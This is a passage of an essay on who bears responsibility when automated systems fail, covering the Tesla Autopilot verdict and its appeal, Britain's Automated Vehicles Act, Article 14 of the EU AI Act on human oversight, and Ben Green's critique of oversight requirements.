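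The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market law firm, points out that the case went to the jury only on strict liability, which doesn't require fault. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation argues that a company that followed industry standards and kept adding warnings can't be guilty of either, and cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

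The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. If the court allows punitive damages at all, the Washington Legal Foundation wants them limited to an amount equal to Tesla's share of the compensation, which would make the total about $85 million. The appeal still appears to be undecided in early December 2026.

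The case also shows how much a finding of responsibility depends on who holds the data. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered them. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Without such data, a jury must rely mostly on the driver's own account, and McGee had told the emergency operator within minutes of the crash that he wasn't looking.

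### The British user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is an attempt to divide responsibility before a crash, whereas a jury does so afterwards. Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anybody monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, then answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

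The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. She still has to be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters like insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her protection ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, even if she hasn't touched the controls.

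Under that last rule, a short warning would make some people legally responsible for a car they weren't yet ready to drive, because a few take many times longer than average to take over. The Act therefore requires the car to give enough time and to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people before anyone settles who was at fault, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

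None of this protects a driver using partial automation, who remains fully responsible, as under UN Regulation 171. A company could therefore sell a car that does nearly all the driving and leave the legal risk with its customers by not applying for authorisation. The Act partly addresses this by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

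The protection for users is not yet available. The government plans to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so in December 2026 anyone sitting at the wheel of a private car in Britain is still legally its driver.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, which is to regulate the supervisor's job. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or diagnose patients. Providers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

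- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together the rules cover three of the four conditions for affecting what a machine does: information, competence and authority. They contain much less about the fourth, which is time. A hospital could give a trained doctor full authority to reject the AI's advice but too little time to check it, for example by assigning 200 cases in one morning.

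The provision on automation bias looks weak, because knowing that an aid could be wrong did little to protect people in the experiments. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That is a better rule if the second person doesn't know what the first one decided.

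Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. For the systems it does cover, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Does human oversight shift the blame?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In 2022 he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight, for the reasons that research on automation bias has shown. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong,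 the agency and the software company can then blame that person.

Suppose a city wants software to recommend which families social workers should investigate, and critics show that it is often wrong. The city then requires a social worker to approve each recommendation. If she catches few of the errors, families are hardly safer than before. But the rule has made it easier to get the software approved, and it has created a moral crumple zone in advance by giving the city somebody to blame.

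Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency goes ahead. This seems reasonable, although such evidence is expensive to collect and can go out of date whenever the software changes.

The best reply to Green is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Someone who has lost a benefit or a job may want a human to hear her side, explain the decision and be able to change it. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a person intervene.

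A person who hears appeals can also be more useful than one who approves every decision. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. An official who skims them all might catch 20 of the errors. Now suppose she hears only appeals, and 150 of the people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 350 others. She has 500 cases to read, and 30% of them contain an error. She can spend 20 times as long on each case, and the people appealing can give her information the software didn't have. If she corrects 80% of the errors she sees, she corrects 120. However, she never sees the cases of the 50 people with wrong decisions who didn't appeal, and they may be the people least able to.

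An appeal also helps only if the decision can still be changed, so it would have been no use to Elaine Herzberg or Naibel Benavides Leon. Where a machine can kill someone within seconds, naming a supervisor gives the public someone to hold to account, but that person may have the least power to prevent the next death. Holding people accountable does more good if it includes those who decided that the machine was ready and that one person watching it would be enough.
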